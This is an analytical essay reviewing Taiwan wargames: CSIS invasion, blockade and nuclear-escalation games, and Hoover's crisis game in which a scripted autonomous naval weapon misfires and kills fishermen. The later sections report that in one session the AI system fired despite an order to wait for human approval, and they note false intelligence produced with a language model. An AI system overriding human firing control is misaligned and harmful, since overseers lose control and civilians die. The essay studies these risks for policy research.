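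Players' results varied widely around these averages. In the games that favoured China, American aircraft losses ranged from 90 to 774, mainly because some teams rushed reinforcements to bases near Taiwan and others held back. The designers therefore warn against reading the numbers as forecasts. The outcomes are stronger evidence than the loss figures, because China's landing fleet was in trouble in nearly every game in which the United States fought.

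Cancian and his co-authors conclude from the 24 games that a successful defence depends on four conditions. Taiwan has to resist. The United States has to join the fighting within days and at full strength. It must be able to use its bases in Japan, because most of its fighters could not take part effectively without them. It also needs enough long-range anti-ship missiles to sink the landing fleet from beyond the range of Chinese air defences.

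Two special scenarios tested what happens without these conditions. When Taiwan fought alone, Chinese tanks reached the presidential palace after 10 weeks, and China suffered about 70,000 casualties on the ground. To find a way for China to win even against the United States, the designers had to keep Japan neutral and take American bombers out of the fight. In this scenario, called "Ragnarok", Taiwanese missiles and American submarines still sank two-thirds of the landing fleet, but China got its army ashore. The United States lost four carriers, 43 cruisers and destroyers, and 15 submarines.

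The supply of missiles is the least certain of the four conditions. In every base game the United States fired its entire stock of about 450 Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles within a week. The outcome then depended heavily on the JASSM-ER, a more plentiful missile designed for land targets. Public information does not show whether it can hit moving ships. The designers assumed in the base scenario that it could, to a limited extent, and when they dropped that assumption China's fleet survived longer and landed more troops. They also assumed that missiles stored in Europe and the Middle East would be available for the Pacific. The war with Iran makes that less certain in the real 2026, since American forces have presumably used some of those missiles and would want to keep others nearby.

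### What denial costs

If these results are roughly right, Beijing has good reason to expect an invasion to fail, which is what deterrence by denial requires. But Cancian and his co-authors warn that even a defence that works may not deter China if it involves such losses, because Beijing could gamble that an American president would stay out rather than accept them. They want the United States to reduce these losses, for example by building concrete shelters for aircraft in Japan and Guam. That would strengthen deterrence by making the defence more likely to hold and an American decision to fight more believable.

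In the game, a show of force meant to deter China gave it a reason to strike first. In the base scenario, the United States responded to China's preparations by sending a second carrier group towards Okinawa and two squadrons of bombers to Guam. American doctrine recommends such moves to signal resolve, but they put the forces within range of China's opening missile strike and made them a tempting target for a surprise attack. American losses fell when the designers kept the carriers and bombers further back. The game could not test whether the signal would have deterred China, because China had already decided to attack. A crisis game would have to weigh the signal's deterrent effect against the incentive it creates to attack first.

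Classified American games have reportedly gone worse for the United States. Cancian and his co-authors suggest this is because some of those games cover only the first days of a war, when the defenders are weakest; others are designed to find weaknesses in American plans; and many rely on an umpire's opinion to decide outcomes. These explanations are plausible but partly guesswork, because the authors had only public descriptions of the classified games. Their own rules also include choices that others would dispute, especially about how fast an army can land under fire. No one has attempted such a landing on this scale since the Second World War.

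### A blockade instead

If an invasion is likely to fail, Beijing may prefer something slower. In a game held by Syracuse University in August 2025, 25 experts planning on Beijing's behalf doubted that a large invasion was its best option. This agrees with the CSIS results, though their view may reflect their own way of thinking more than Beijing's (mirror imaging). The game also suggests that successful denial would not end the danger, because it could push China towards a blockade or the kind of coast guard quarantine that American planners find hard to answer.

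CSIS ran 26 games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, set in 2028. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) describes four levels of escalation for each side. China can board merchant ships with its coast guard, attack them with submarines and mines, use open force at sea, or widen the war to Taiwan itself and to American forces. On the other side, Taiwan can stay close to its coast or attack the ships enforcing the blockade. The United States can then fight within the blockaded zone or strike Chinese forces outside it, including on the mainland. In 21 games, the designers fixed each side at one level and calculated how much cargo got through. In the other five, players could escalate as they liked.

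Taiwan's military could defeat a blockade by the coast guard and other non-military vessels, but it could not cope once China used military force. Without American intervention, submarines and mines destroyed 40 percent of the ships bound for Taiwan, even when the United States kept Taiwan supplied with ammunition. Natural gas ran out after about 10 days in every scenario. Without fresh deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that electricity production might fall to 20 percent of its normal level, which would stop all manufacturing, including computer chip production. Food was not a problem. When the United States did intervene, its convoys usually kept Taiwan supplied, though often huge numbers of ships and aircraft were lost.

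The five open games provide the most evidence about escalation. Players were reluctant to escalate, but in most of these games they answered what they saw as an escalation with a slightly larger one of their own. Two games ended in general war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Five games are too few to estimate how often a crisis would escalate, but they show how it can happen when each team believes it is only responding. The fixed games also suggest pressure to escalate, because at most levels of escalation one or both sides were suffering enough to want to change the rules.

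The findings on deterrence are mixed. A blockade brought China losses and risks, and it was a poor preparation for an invasion because it gave warning and China could lose ships that it would need for the landing. That might deter a cautious leader. However, a blockade would let Beijing start at a low level of escalation and leave Washington to choose between firing on Chinese forces and watching Taiwan run out of power. Cancian and his co-authors note that the United States could take a week or two to build a coalition before using force against a blockade, but would not have that time in an invasion. They also point out that Taiwan faces an awkward choice, because mines and land-based missiles work best against an invasion, but breaking a blockade takes ships and aircraft, which China would destroy in the first hours of an invasion.

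The blockade games excluded nuclear weapons, and the published summary doesn't mention AI or drones. The omission of AI and drones matters most at the lowest level of escalation, where a coast guard crew tries to board a merchant ship without opening fire. An automated weapon that misclassified such an encounter could escalate the conflict without anyone having chosen to.

### Drones under the water

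American commanders hope that large numbers of drones can hold off a landing fleet while other forces arrive, a concept known as "hellscape". The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* game, published in November 2025, tested long-range undersea drones, which are one part of that concept. In the game, the drones were useful in large numbers but not decisive, and they performed poorly in the shallow water of the Strait.

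That limit is significant because the landing fleet would be in the Strait. In the CSIS invasion game, crewed American submarines did great damage there, but there were too few of them, and Chinese patrols and minefields wore them down. *Aquatic Tiger* suggests that undersea drones would be less useful as a cheap way to add to those submarines in the Strait than in the deeper waters around the island, where they could threaten the warships protecting the landing or free crewed submarines for the Strait.

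The game also suggests that AI would add only modestly to deterrence. Autonomy lets a drone keep hunting for targets without radio contact, but the drone is still limited by shallow water and the size of its warhead. Expecting these drones would add to a Beijing planner's doubts that an invasion would succeed, but would give the planner little new reason to call it off.

### What drives players to nuclear weapons

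The invasion game left out nuclear weapons. In *'A bloody mess' with 'terrible loss of life'* (Insinna and Katz, 2022), Becca Wasser, a wargamer who took part, said this made sense for keeping the game manageable. But it meant that players did not have to consider whether their conventional attacks might provoke a nuclear one.

CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later added nuclear weapons to the same game and moved it to 2028. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) reports on 15 games with 85 players, about a third of whom were generals, admirals, former senior officials or senior scholars. The players acted as the military commanders of China, the United States and Japan. The American team also controlled Taiwan's forces, so Taiwan could not surrender. The designers varied whether American forces could attack the Chinese mainland and whether China had low-yield nuclear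 weapons. They did not test whether AI-enabled targeting or a misfire by an automated weapon could lead to nuclear use.

Commanders could recommend nuclear use, but the control team, acting as both governments, made the decision. It approved every request because it wanted to study as many nuclear wars as possible. The players did not know this. The number of nuclear wars in these games therefore does not show how likely nuclear war is. Real political leaders would probably refuse some requests, as every leader of a nuclear power has refused or avoided using nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

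In eight of the 15 games, a team used nuclear weapons to destroy targets. The China team did so first in seven of them and the US team in one. China teams also set off nuclear explosions high above the earth in three games, to disable electronics without killing people directly. In two of those games, neither side escalated further.

All seven China teams that used nuclear weapons for destruction were losing on the ground. The Chinese landing fleet shrank as the defenders attacked it, while the Chinese troops on Taiwan needed more supplies. Between the third and fifth weeks, deliveries fell below what the troops needed to keep fighting. The China team then had to choose between accepting bad terms, fighting on towards defeat and using nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 15 games reached this point.

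A failed invasion might also bring down the Communist Party. Beijing could hardly present the war as a success if tens of thousands of hungry Chinese soldiers surrendered on camera. A leader who expects to lose power anyway has little more to lose by taking a desperate risk, even one that would be reckless for the country. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection". Some China specialists among the players thought Chinese leaders would take such a risk, while others believed the party was secure enough to survive a defeat and try again later. Most thought Beijing would recoil from using nuclear weapons on people in Taiwan, whom it regards as compatriots.

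That reluctance matters because the China teams usually struck Taiwan. They expected an attack on American bases in Japan to bring nuclear retaliation, and ships at sea were hard to hit because nuclear missiles cannot follow a moving target. One team used 48 warheads to be sure of destroying a carrier and a group of escorts. Most teams aimed at Taiwanese troops behind the front line. The designers estimated that these attacks killed between 80,000 and 350,000 civilians, far outnumbering the soldiers they targeted.

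The only American team to use nuclear weapons first was also afraid of losing. In the first week of a typical game, the United States and Japan lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships. This team took such losses as a sign of defeat, although the control team thought the war was following its usual course and would turn in America's favour. The American team fired more than 1,000 warheads at China's nuclear forces. China retaliated with its remaining weapons, causing several million American civilian casualties, and the United States let China keep the part of Taiwan it held. Another American team also panicked and accepted the same terms after a week of conventional war. Both teams misread a war they were likely to win, which is an argument for letting leaders experience such losses in a wargame before they face them in a war.

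### What did not lead to nuclear use

The games gave little support to some common fears about nuclear escalation. American conventional strikes on the Chinese mainland never led a China team to consider nuclear weapons seriously, although China often answered by attacking Japan with conventional missiles. Inadvertent attacks on China's nuclear forces did not lead to nuclear escalation either. In two games, American forces hunting ordinary Chinese submarines also sank some that carried nuclear missiles. In another, they destroyed nuclear warheads while attacking conventional rocket units. Each time, the China team concluded that it could still retaliate against the United States and carried on as before.

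These results are useful but limited. The losses of nuclear forces were small, and the players were commanders told by the designers to judge nuclear use by its military value. A real leader might react less calmly to the sinking of a missile submarine. The war was also already under way, so one more mistake changed little. The games did not include a deadly mistake before the war, when both governments are still deciding whether to fight and such a mistake could matter much more.

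By contrast, in one of two exercises by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the China team fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at Guam in response to attacks on the mainland (CNAS 2023). This shows that experienced players can see mainland strikes as a reason for nuclear use, though one case does not outweigh a larger series in which it never happened, especially as the two projects used different methods. CSIS's advice that American planners should accept more risk in striking the mainland therefore looks too confident.

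### Why offers did more than threats

How a nuclear war ended depended heavily on the American reply. Seven China teams struck first when their invasion was failing, with these results:

| American response | Games | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew, at once or after first fighting on | 2 | China kept the territory it held on Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept the territory it held on Taiwan |
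| Attacked cities, or military targets inside them | 3 | General nuclear war, with hundreds of millions of deaths |
| Attacked Chinese troops on Taiwan | 1 | The invasion force was destroyed, and the island's pre-war status returned |

In one of the three general nuclear wars, both teams used threats and attacks to try to make the other stop, but each treated the other's moves as a reason to continue. The China team fired a single nuclear weapon at the Taiwanese leadership's bunker in Taipei, killing about 80,000 people. The American team tried to keep fighting with conventional weapons. China then threatened Japan, and the Americans attacked Chinese cities to show resolve. China responded in kind.

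American nuclear superiority did not help deter the China teams either. They knew that the United States had about 1,550 warheads to China's 840 in the game, but they also knew that some of their missiles would survive any American attack, so they doubted that the United States would risk its own cities over Taiwan. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* uses these results to argue against building a larger American arsenal.

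Diplomacy gave a losing side a way to end the war short of surrender. After each turn, either team could propose a ceasefire on one of four set terms or on terms of its own. Under the set terms, Chinese troops could surrender, they could withdraw in stages and get their prisoners back, China could keep an enclave on Taiwan, or American forces could leave the area. Surrender and a staged withdrawal both leave Taiwan autonomous, but a withdrawal would spare Beijing the pictures of captured soldiers and let it claim that it had only meant to punish the island. Cancian and his co-authors compare this to China's unsuccessful invasion of Vietnam in 1979, when Beijing accepted military losses because it had made its political point. Five of the 15 games ended with a staged withdrawal.

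Even after one American team destroyed the Chinese force on Taiwan with nuclear weapons, the China team nearly replied with more nuclear strikes. It held back only when the Americans promised not to recognise Taiwanese independence.

The case for diplomacy is persuasive, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against attacking cities. Three American teams attacked cities, and all three games ended in catastrophe. The games did not randomly vary the ceasefire offers, so it is impossible to say how many China teams would have held back if they had received better terms earlier. The control team also approved every settlement, whereas in reality Congress, Taipei and Tokyo would all want a say. In one game, a frightened Japan team pushed the United States into accepting a Chinese enclave.

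The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, published in January 2026, takes a more optimistic view of nuclear war. It describes a tabletop exercise run by the conservative think tank. The organisers wrote nuclear escalation into the scenario, three weeks into a war in 2030, so the exercise cannot show how likely such escalation is. They concluded that the pressure to use nuclear weapons could come even more from the American-led side than from China, and that both sides could keep the exchange limited. They also saw an acute shortage of smaller American nuclear weapons, whereas no American team in the CSIS and MIT games asked for more. Nuclear war did not always stay limited in the other games, where three of the seven nuclear wars that China teams began ended in general destruction.

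### The danger in a successful defence

In the 2023 invasion games, the defenders succeeded by sinking the landing fleet and leaving Chinese troops on Taiwan without supplies. In the 2024 nuclear games, that same success drove China teams to nuclear weapons. So the missiles, bases and allies that make an invasion likely to fail also make it likely that, if Beijing invades anyway, it will face a humiliating defeat while holding a large nuclear arsenal.

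A weak defence would not be safer, because it would make an invasion more attractive, and the American team that started a nuclear war did so because it thought it was losing. Denial reduces the chance of war but makes one particular week of the war more dangerous. Whether it is worth the added danger depends on how much it reduces the chance of war, which games that begin with the invasion cannot measure.

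Players in the two invasion games whose assumptions most favoured the defenders suggested afterwards that escalation might be least likely if an invasion failed quickly, because Beijing would have fewer soldiers to rescue and less invested in the campaign. In both games, China lost most of its fleet in the first days and had few troops ashore. This is only the players' impression, and neither game included nuclear weapons. If they are right, the most dangerous defence is one that wins slowly, after China has landed an army that it can neither supply nor bring home.

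The designers' remedy is to prepare, before any war begins, terms that Beijing could accept. This also weakens deterrence, because a leader who expects to get the army back and claim a victory at home risks less by invading than one who expects ruin. Washington could reduce that problem by drafting the terms privately and offering them only once an invasion was failing. But it would then have only the few days between the collapse of Chinese supplies and a decision to use nuclear weapons to reach Beijing and persuade it that the offer was genuine.

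## How does the Hoover Institution's game put an AI weapon into a Taiwan crisis?

Unlike the CSIS games, the Hoover Institution's crisis game starts before a war, when rival ships are crowding each other near Taiwan and nobody has died. A team playing American officials advises the president on how much freedom to give a new AI-enabled defence system. The system then kills Chinese citizens by mistake, and the team has to recommend a response.

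### The game and its players

Jacquelyn Schneider built the game with two other Stanford researchers, Max Lamparth and Harold Trinkunas. She first ran it in August 2023, three months after launching Hoover's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative. The Hoover Institution says she had by then run more than 100 wargames in five years. The initiative runs research games, trains policymakers and keeps a public archive so that others can repeat or change its games, according to the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative*.

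The game's title in the archive, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas), reveals its plot. The archive record dates the series from 8 August 2023 to 19 November 2024. For guests at an early session, the Hoover Institution's *US-PRC Maritime Crisis Game* (2023) described the game more neutrally as a study of advanced technology and decisions in international crises, with no hint of an accident.

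*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which compares the human players with language models, gives the fullest account of the rules. It reports 214 players in 48 teams, with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence agencies, other parts of government and universities. The players came from many countries, but the authors acknowledge a bias towards the American point of view.

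Before play, each person fills in a short survey about China's role in the world and the military use of advanced technology. The organisers then assign people to teams at random so that friends or colleagues do not form their own groups. The game has two moves of about an hour each, and players fill in another survey after each move.

Each team plays the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, the second-ranking officials who prepare decisions for the president. The six roles are the deputy national security adviser, who chairs, the deputy secretaries of defence and state, the deputy director of national intelligence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific. The 214 players formed 48 teams, an average of four or five players each, so teams must often have left roles empty or given one player more than one role.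 The researchers wrote China's moves in advance, so nobody plays China.

The committee plans for one week and can use only the forces already in the region, along with diplomacy, sanctions and other non-military tools. It may ask for reinforcements but should not expect them to arrive in time. *U.S.‐PRC Crisis Simulation*, the Hoover Institution's briefing for players, lists marines on Okinawa, four fighter squadrons in Japan and one further group of warships ready to sail. China's Eastern Theatre Command has three army groups, 28 surface warships, nine fighter brigades and eight missile brigades nearby, and the players do not know how many of the ships are ready.

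### The road to the incident

The scenario is set in 2026, three years after the series began. In April an unusually large group of Chinese bombers flies into Taiwan's air defence identification zone. In May the United States announces that it will supply Taiwan with advanced anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles, long-range artillery, anti-tank missiles and their command systems. Analysts expect the package to make an invasion significantly less likely to succeed, but warn that up to 1,000 American advisers would have to stay on the island to help Taiwan's forces use it. The American secretary of state then meets Taiwan's foreign minister at a conference in South America, and an article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, calls the meeting a "blatant act of hostility".

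China responds in June with a large exercise that looks like a rehearsal for an invasion, and some of its forces cross into Taiwan's territorial waters and airspace. The United States sends a carrier strike group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts) led by the USS Ronald Reagan from Japan towards the Strait, and a second group from San Diego. Chinese navy, coast guard and maritime militia vessels begin to follow the Reagan group. The militia is mostly fishing boats whose crews the state organises to support its navy and coast guard.

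Up to this point, the crisis is inadvertent escalation. The arms package is meant to strengthen deterrence by denial, and Beijing responds by practising the attack the package is meant to prevent. The real 2026 has differed from the script, with a large arms package stalled in Washington and the carrier based in Japan away in the Middle East for part of the year. But each side in the script treats its own step as a reply, much as players did in CSIS's open-ended blockade games.

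The Chinese coast guard orders the carrier group to leave. Militia boats cut close to American ships, risking collisions, while Chinese fighters fly overhead and repeatedly lock their weapons systems onto American ships and aircraft. An American destroyer has a mechanical fault that makes it hard to steer, and it tries to get past Chinese warships to return to port. The militia boats crowd it more aggressively. When a helicopter brings extra security personnel to the destroyer, militia crews shoot at it with light weapons. Nobody is reported hurt, and the American commander decides not to return fire.

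The briefing then describes overworked crews, commanders who disagree about how to interpret their rules of engagement, and existing human-operated defences that cannot respond quickly enough to the growing number of threats. Players therefore first encounter the AI system as a solution to these problems. Some teams might have been warier of it if they had first read about past failures of automated defences.

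### The weapon

The fictional system connects the defences of every ship in the carrier group. It tells friend from foe and decides which targets to engage first and how. It also needs fewer sailors and less maintenance, and uses ammunition more sparingly. The system has passed all its tests and is in service in the region, but no one has used it in a crisis.

The AI weapon can run with a human in the loop or fully autonomously. Full autonomy makes it 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat. The gain comes entirely from engaging targets faster, but autonomy does not make the weapon better at recognising them.

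That distinction matters because there are fishing boats around the ships. Aegis and Phalanx, the real systems that can fire automatically, mainly exist to stop missiles and aircraft, and something that flies towards a warship at nearly the speed of sound is probably hostile. A fishing boat that comes too close could be trying to ram, to intimidate or just to get out of the way. A fast response helps much less against boats than against missiles, because boats are slow and the hard part is judging what their crews intend.

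The commander of the carrier group has asked for permission to switch the system on and for new rules of engagement to govern it. Only the president can authorise its use. He asks the committee for a recommendation and gives it three priorities, in this order:

1. Protect the lives of American service members.
2. Minimise damage to the ships of the Reagan group.
3. Avoid escalating the crisis with China.

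Read literally, this ranking favours autonomy, because a faster defence might save American lives and the risk of escalation comes last. But a war with China would kill far more American sailors than the militia boats could, so a team that puts American lives first also has to worry about escalation. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that no choice is best, and doing nothing also carries risks.

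### The first move

Each team writes down the outcome it wants from the crisis and ticks its orders on a form with seven options. Three of them divide the work between people and the AI:

| Setting | Who chooses the target | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire | AI | AI |
| Manual firing control | AI | Human |
| Full human control | Human | Human |

The other four options concern when to shoot. The team can let the commander fire at Chinese vessels close to the group with any suitable weapon, or order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, hold fire unless the president approves, or hold fire no matter what. Teams can choose any number of options, so they can combine a setting for the AI with a limit on when to shoot.

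Some combinations are hard to carry out. For example, automatic fire makes little sense if the ships may not fire without the president's approval. "Hold fire unless fired upon" is ambiguous because the militia has already shot at the helicopter. One team might think the ships should wait for a new attack, while another might think the condition has been met.

The form also leaves out some arrangements that real crews could use. It has no separate box for a human on the loop, and a team cannot choose automatic fire against missiles and aircraft while keeping human control over any shot at a boat. That would be an obvious compromise in this crisis, because it would keep the machine's speed for the threats that leave no time to think. A team that ticked manual control may have distrusted the AI in general, or may only have wanted a person to decide about the fishing boats.

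### Accuracy and training

The researchers randomly vary two details of the briefing between teams, the system's accuracy in tests and the crew's training. The system has assessed threats correctly either 70 to 85 percent or 95 to 99 percent of the time. With basic training, everyone in the crew has taken a computer-based course, but only some sailors have practised on the system itself. With extensive training, the crew knows the system well, and the navy has also evaluated it under stress in conditions much like those of the crisis. Each team sees only one of the four combinations.

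If players base their trust in an AI weapon on the evidence for it, teams with the accurate system and the well-trained crew should be more willing to use it. If they have a fixed view of weapons that fire on their own, the system's accuracy and the crew's training should make little difference.

Even the better system would make mistakes in a crisis like this one. The script later describes hundreds of incidents over three days. In 300 encounters, a system that is right 95 to 99 percent of the time would misjudge 3 to 15, and one that is right 70 to 85 percent of the time would misjudge 45 to 90, though not every misjudgement would lead to a shot. The briefing does not give separate rates for missed threats, which could lead to American deaths, and false alarms, which could kill Chinese fishermen. A team would need both rates to weigh the president's priorities against each other.

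### The accident

The second move begins three days later. The president has decided to use the autonomous weapon, regardless of what the team recommended. One of the destroyers connected to the system opens fire on militia vessels near the carrier group and causes "significant Chinese casualties". The organisers tell every team that the system did not perform as intended. They do not say what went wrong or whether a sailor could have stopped it.

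People in China immediately treat the dead fishermen as heroes, and users of Chinese social media demand that their government punish the United States. Taiwan's government is silent, as are America's allies, who are waiting to see what Washington does.

China's reaction is the third treatment. In the restrained version, the foreign ministry expresses outrage but calls for calm. The PLA announces live-fire exercises and warns other countries to keep out of parts of the East China Sea and the Taiwan Strait, but American intelligence sees no new deployments. The text is slightly confusing because Chinese maritime forces still operate close to the carrier group even though the militia and coast guard have withdrawn from it. Both can be true only if the remaining ships belong to the navy.

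In the other version, China uses the moment to change the situation around Taiwan. American intelligence learns that Xi said in a secret speech that the time is ripe for reunification. Beijing declares the seas around the island to be its internal waters, begins regulating all flights to and from Taiwan, and threatens to use "all necessary measures" to enforce its claims. This resembles CSIS's quarantine scenario, except that Beijing states its claim openly.

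The two versions differ in several ways. A team facing the assertive China learns about Xi's intentions and also sees a direct challenge to Taiwan's access to the outside world. If such teams respond more forcefully, the researchers cannot tell which difference was the cause.

The team then writes a plan and chooses from 11 kinds of response. One is military action, divided into deterring, defending and attacking. The others include diplomacy, economic punishment or incentives, cyber operations, special operations, intelligence gathering, greater weapons production and calling up reserves or conscripts. The list does not include nuclear weapons, and it has no separate options for an apology, compensation for the families or switching off the AI system. A team that chooses "diplomacy" could therefore mean an apology or a threat, and only its written plan would show which.

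### Why every team gets the same accident

*Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, Schneider's archived record of an earlier two-move game, uses the term "fixed adjudication" for scripted results. In the AI game, the accident happens whether a team asked for automatic fire or ordered its ships to hold fire at all costs. This is hard to reconcile with Schneider's own definition of a wargame, which requires that decisions have consequences. Players presumably do not know during the first move that their advice will not affect the result, so they still have reason to take it seriously.

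The script makes the teams comparable. If only teams that chose automatic fire had an accident, the researchers would not learn how more cautious teams react to one, and they could not separate the effect of the accident from the boldness that led to it. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a War on the Rocks essay about AI players, uses the term "analytic wargame" for a game built like an experiment in this way. The three treatments produce eight combinations, with an average of six teams each. That is few for comparing single combinations, but a comparison of the two Chinese reactions can use all 48 teams.

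The game can therefore show how people respond to a deadly misfire and whether Chinese restraint changes their response. It cannot show how likely a misfire is, because the accident happens in every session, even when the system is 99 percent accurate and the crew is well trained. Estimating that likelihood would require tests and operating records of real systems, and the estimate would also have to cover errors that arise in other ways. For example, Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts a CNN report that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 because of false intelligence that an analyst had produced with a language model.

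The game also has no version in which a sailor, rather than an AI system, causes the same deaths, so researchers cannot tell whether players react differently because a machine was responsible. Players might find it easier to apologise for a machine's error, or they might fear that Beijing would not believe the explanation. Adding a treatment with a human error would help to answer this, but it would require many more teams.

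Every team faces the same event, but a team that recommended automatic fire has helped cause the deaths, while one that opposed it can blame the president. The game ends with the team's response, so nobody finds out whether that response would have calmed Beijing or angered it further.

In December 2023, George Mason University ran an adaptation of the Hoover scenario with a live opponent. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the game, which kept the crippled destroyer and the shots at a helicopter. University staff played China and responded to the players over three turns. The crisis grew through cyberattacks, threats to shipping and an attack on an American satellite rather than through a misfire. China backed down against a human committee that threatened force, but seized Taiwan's outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu when a language model played the committee. A live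 opponent can make the outcome depend on the players' choices, but the organisers gave both committees the same new developments during the game, and China's reported moves differed only at the end. Each committee also played only once, so chance may explain much of the difference between them.

### The version with Chinese leaders

Schneider has also run the game with players on the Chinese side. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article for the news site Vox, Keating (2026) describes a session he joined in Washington in autumn 2025. The players were political staffers from both American parties and specialists on China policy. They acted as vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the PLA, and had to advise him.

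The story has the same outline. The United States announces missiles for Taiwan, China holds exercises, and the USS Abraham Lincoln arrives to train with Australian and Japanese forces. Chinese militia crews shoot at an American helicopter but hurt no one. This time, a Chinese naval commander asks to switch on an AI system that coordinates the defences of all Chinese ships in the region. The system was 95 percent accurate in tests but has never been used in combat.

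A few days later the Chinese system fires on an American ship, killing some of the people on board. American politicians and journalists call for revenge, and the US Navy begins joint patrols with Taiwan's. Chinese intelligence indicates that Trump is close to announcing a formal alliance with Taiwan and stationing troops there, which would directly challenge Beijing's claim to the island.

In both versions, the players' own side has killed people by mistake and has to deal with the other side's anger. The American system kills the crews of militia boats, whom the Chinese public regards as fishermen, while the Chinese system kills people aboard an American naval vessel. A team may find one of these attacks easier to explain as an accident, so differences in how teams play the two versions would not simply reflect which country they represent.

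Keating and his teammates had told the system to wait for a human order before firing, and it fired anyway. The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence that human approval fails in practice. The players were Americans imagining how Chinese generals would think, and they may have assumed that the generals think as Americans do. Jaffer and Jones raise the same concern about the Americans who played China at George Mason. The Washington session can show how American policy specialists expect Chinese leaders to treat such a weapon, and that expectation could influence American decisions in a real crisis.

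## What did players of the Hoover game decide, and what does that show?

Players of the Hoover game generally wanted a person to keep some control over the AI weapon. Their choices depended on how China reacted to the accident, but not detectably on how accurate the weapon was or how much training its crew had. The published results cover 48 teams, which is a lot for a wargame but not for an experiment.

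### How the teams set the weapon

Schneider described the human players' choices in a Hoover Institution interview, after about 300 people had played. She said that "people don't trust the AI". Players hedged by preferring some human oversight, even if it made the weapon less effective, but nobody wanted the sailors to work without any help from the AI. These preferences best fit manual firing control, the one setting of the three on the form that leaves only the final shot to a person. Her findings were preliminary, and she did not say how many teams chose each setting.

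Lamparth and colleagues do not give those numbers either. They report how the human teams differed from language models that played the same game. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose automatic fire more often than people did, and its successor, GPT-4, chose manual firing control more often than people did. These comparisons do not show how often the human teams chose each option. If GPT-4 chose manual control in nearly every game, human teams could have chosen it less often and still chosen it in most games.

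The human teams gave the AI less freedom than GPT-3.5 did, but they were not more cautious in every respect. Both models told the ships to "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the human teams did. A team that distrusts an automatic weapon can still be willing to let a commander shoot.

Keating's article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* has the only clear count, and it covers one session, which he joined in autumn 2025. The players advised Xi, and every group kept a human in the loop despite assurances that the system was reliable. They stuck to that decision however dangerous the crisis became, presumably including in the second move, when the weapon had already fired without permission. If so, the session is also the only evidence of how players treat the weapon after it fails, because the American version's form for the second move has no box for changing the weapon's setting.

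This is one participant's account of one session, and he had agreed not to name or quote the others. Keating does not say how many groups there were. If there were four, all four would favour human approval about a quarter of the time even if only 70 percent of such groups favoured it (0.7⁴ is 0.24). The players were also similar to one another, as all were Washington staffers or China specialists. If every group read the same accuracy figure, the session cannot show whether a more or less accurate system would have changed their minds.

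### Accuracy, training and China's reaction

Neither the system's accuracy in tests nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams chose.

An earlier analysis by Lamparth and colleagues, with 107 players in 21 teams, found that accuracy tended to matter, but the effect was not statistically significant. The later results for 48 teams do not mention it. A real effect usually becomes clearer as the sample grows, so its omission is some evidence against a large effect of accuracy, but does not rule out a moderate one.

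China's reaction did have a statistically significant effect, but the paper doesn't report its size or direction. Presumably, teams that faced the assertive China recommended more forceful responses than those that faced the restrained one. The effect was probably not small, because when about half the teams choose an option, a gap between two groups of 24 has to reach roughly 28 percentage points, or seven teams, to be significant.

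This suggests that Washington's response to a misfire would depend partly on what Beijing did in the days afterwards. Chinese leaders would therefore have some power to keep the accident from escalating, or to exploit it.

However, the result may have little to do with the accident. A team of American officials would probably react to a Chinese claim over Taiwan's sea and airspace even if nobody had died. The game has no version in which China makes that claim without an accident, so the researchers cannot separate the response to the claim from the response to the crisis that the AI caused.

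### How large an effect the game could miss

A small experiment can show no effect either because the treatment does nothing or because there were too few teams to detect its effect. A short calculation shows how large an effect the Hoover game could have missed.

Suppose that 24 teams had the more accurate system and 24 the less accurate one, and that about half of all teams chose some option, such as automatic fire. Even if accuracy made no difference, the two groups would rarely match exactly. The typical size of the chance difference between them (the standard error) is

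√(0.5 × 0.5 / 24 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 24) = 0.144, or about 14 percentage points.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. They also usually want an 80 percent probability of detecting a real effect (the test's power). To meet both standards, the real difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). The standard error here is 0.144, so the game could reliably detect an effect of accuracy only if it was at least about 40 percentage points, for example if 30 percent of teams chose automatic fire with the weaker system and 70 percent with the better one.

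A smaller effect could still be important to a navy. For example, better test results might raise the share of teams choosing automatic fire from 40 to 60 percent. An experiment with 48 teams would detect that change only about 28 percent of the time.

The same calculation for other numbers of teams shows how slowly the game becomes more sensitive:

| Teams | Smallest difference detected reliably |
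|---|---|
| 21 (the earlier analysis) | 61 points |
| 48 (the published total) | 40 points |
| 67 (roughly the 300 players Schneider mentions) | 34 points |
| 194 | 20 points |

The 214 players produced only 48 sets of decisions, because each team hands in one form. Adding players to existing teams would therefore not help much. The last row would take nearly 900 players at the same average team size.

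If automatic fire was unpopular, as Schneider's summary suggests, the change needed for reliable detection is slightly smaller but still large. For example, if only 10 percent of teams chose automatic fire with the weaker system, about 45 percent would have to choose it with the better one.

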